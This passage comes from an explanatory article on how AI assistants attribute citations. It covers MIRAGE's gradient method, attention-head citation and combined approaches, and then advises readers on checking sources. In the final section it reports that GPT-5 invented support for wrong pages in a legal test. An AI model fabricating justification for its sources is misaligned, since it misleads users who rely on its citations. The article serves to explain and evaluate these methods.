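2. For each affected part, it uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the words in the documents that mattered most.
3. It cites the documents that contain those words.

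If the model would have given 1932 just as confidently without any documents, step 1 finds little difference and MIRAGE adds no citation for the date. The missing citation suggests that the model didn't need the page, but not that the model ignored it.

On 1,144 test cases in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels up to 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an entailment judge that worked on machine translations. Qi and colleagues argue that an entailment judge finds sources that could plausibly support an answer, whether or not the model used them. But the human labels record whether a document supports the answer, so the comparison can't show that MIRAGE is better at finding the documents the model used.

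*Reading Citations from Attention* relies on a single attention head, one of the parts that move information from the documents to the answer. The model writes its answer without any instruction to cite, while software records how the head divides its attention among the source sentences. For each clause of the answer, each sentence gets the score

score = share of attention − spread of attention,

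where the spread is 0 if all the attention goes to one sentence and 1 if it is even. The method adds a citation if the score is above −0.7. With four source sentences and even attention, each score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the clause gets no citation. If one sentence gets 70% of the attention and the others 10% each, its score is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02, and the clause cites it.

The method reached a citation F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 across models, better than prompting the models to cite or matching sources afterwards, without making the answers less correct. However, those scores rely on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the citations supported the answers. The researchers chose the attention head because it tended to attend to sentences similar in meaning to the answer. A head chosen this way may be good at finding matching text without having much effect on what the model writes. Deleting the sentences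 it points to would test whether they affect the answer.

Buchmann and Gurevych combined citations from attention, the model's own output and a separate search, which improved citation recall by at least 5% on average over the model's own citations. Attention alone did better on some tasks, with gains of at least 10% on datasets they hadn't used for development. However, it partly failed when answers required complex reasoning. The method needs an extra pass through the model because fast implementations of attention don't store the attention values, but this takes much less compute than several new calls.

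A model can misread a page that influences its answer, so even an accurate measure of influence won't always bring answers and sources into agreement. A developer who wants to cite pages that both influenced and support an answer needs to check influence and support separately. If a page influenced a claim but contradicts it, the system should reconsider the claim. If a page supports a claim but had no detectable influence on it, the system could present the page as further reading instead of as the origin of the claim.

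### What can a reader do?

The most useful check is to open the source, not just hover over the link. On a long page, the quickest way to check a claim is to search for its number, name or date. If the assistant wrote that the bridge opened in 1930, a search for "1930" leads to the sentence about the arch, which exposes the error. Finding the number doesn't by itself confirm the claim, because it may refer to a different event, drug or group of people. The page may also be wrong or have changed since the assistant read it, so an important claim needs a second source that doesn't rely on the first.

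The next step is to compare the qualifiers in the source and the answer. Overstatements and added details are far more common than direct contradictions, so a reader who looks only for contradictions will miss most of the problems. The source and the answer often differ only in words such as "may", "in adults" or "in one trial". Recognizing which differences matter takes some knowledge of the subject. For example, a patient might not realize that a missing age limit changes the advice.

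A reader can also ask the assistant for the exact sentence it relied on, then search the page for it. The search takes a few seconds and shows whether the sentence is there. Asking for an explanation is less useful because a model may invent support, as GPT-5 did for many of the wrong pages in Verma's legal test. Even if the sentence is on the page and fits the claim, it shows only that the page supports the claim. The assistant may have found the sentence after the reader asked for it, and its reply can't show whether the sentence played any part in the original answer.
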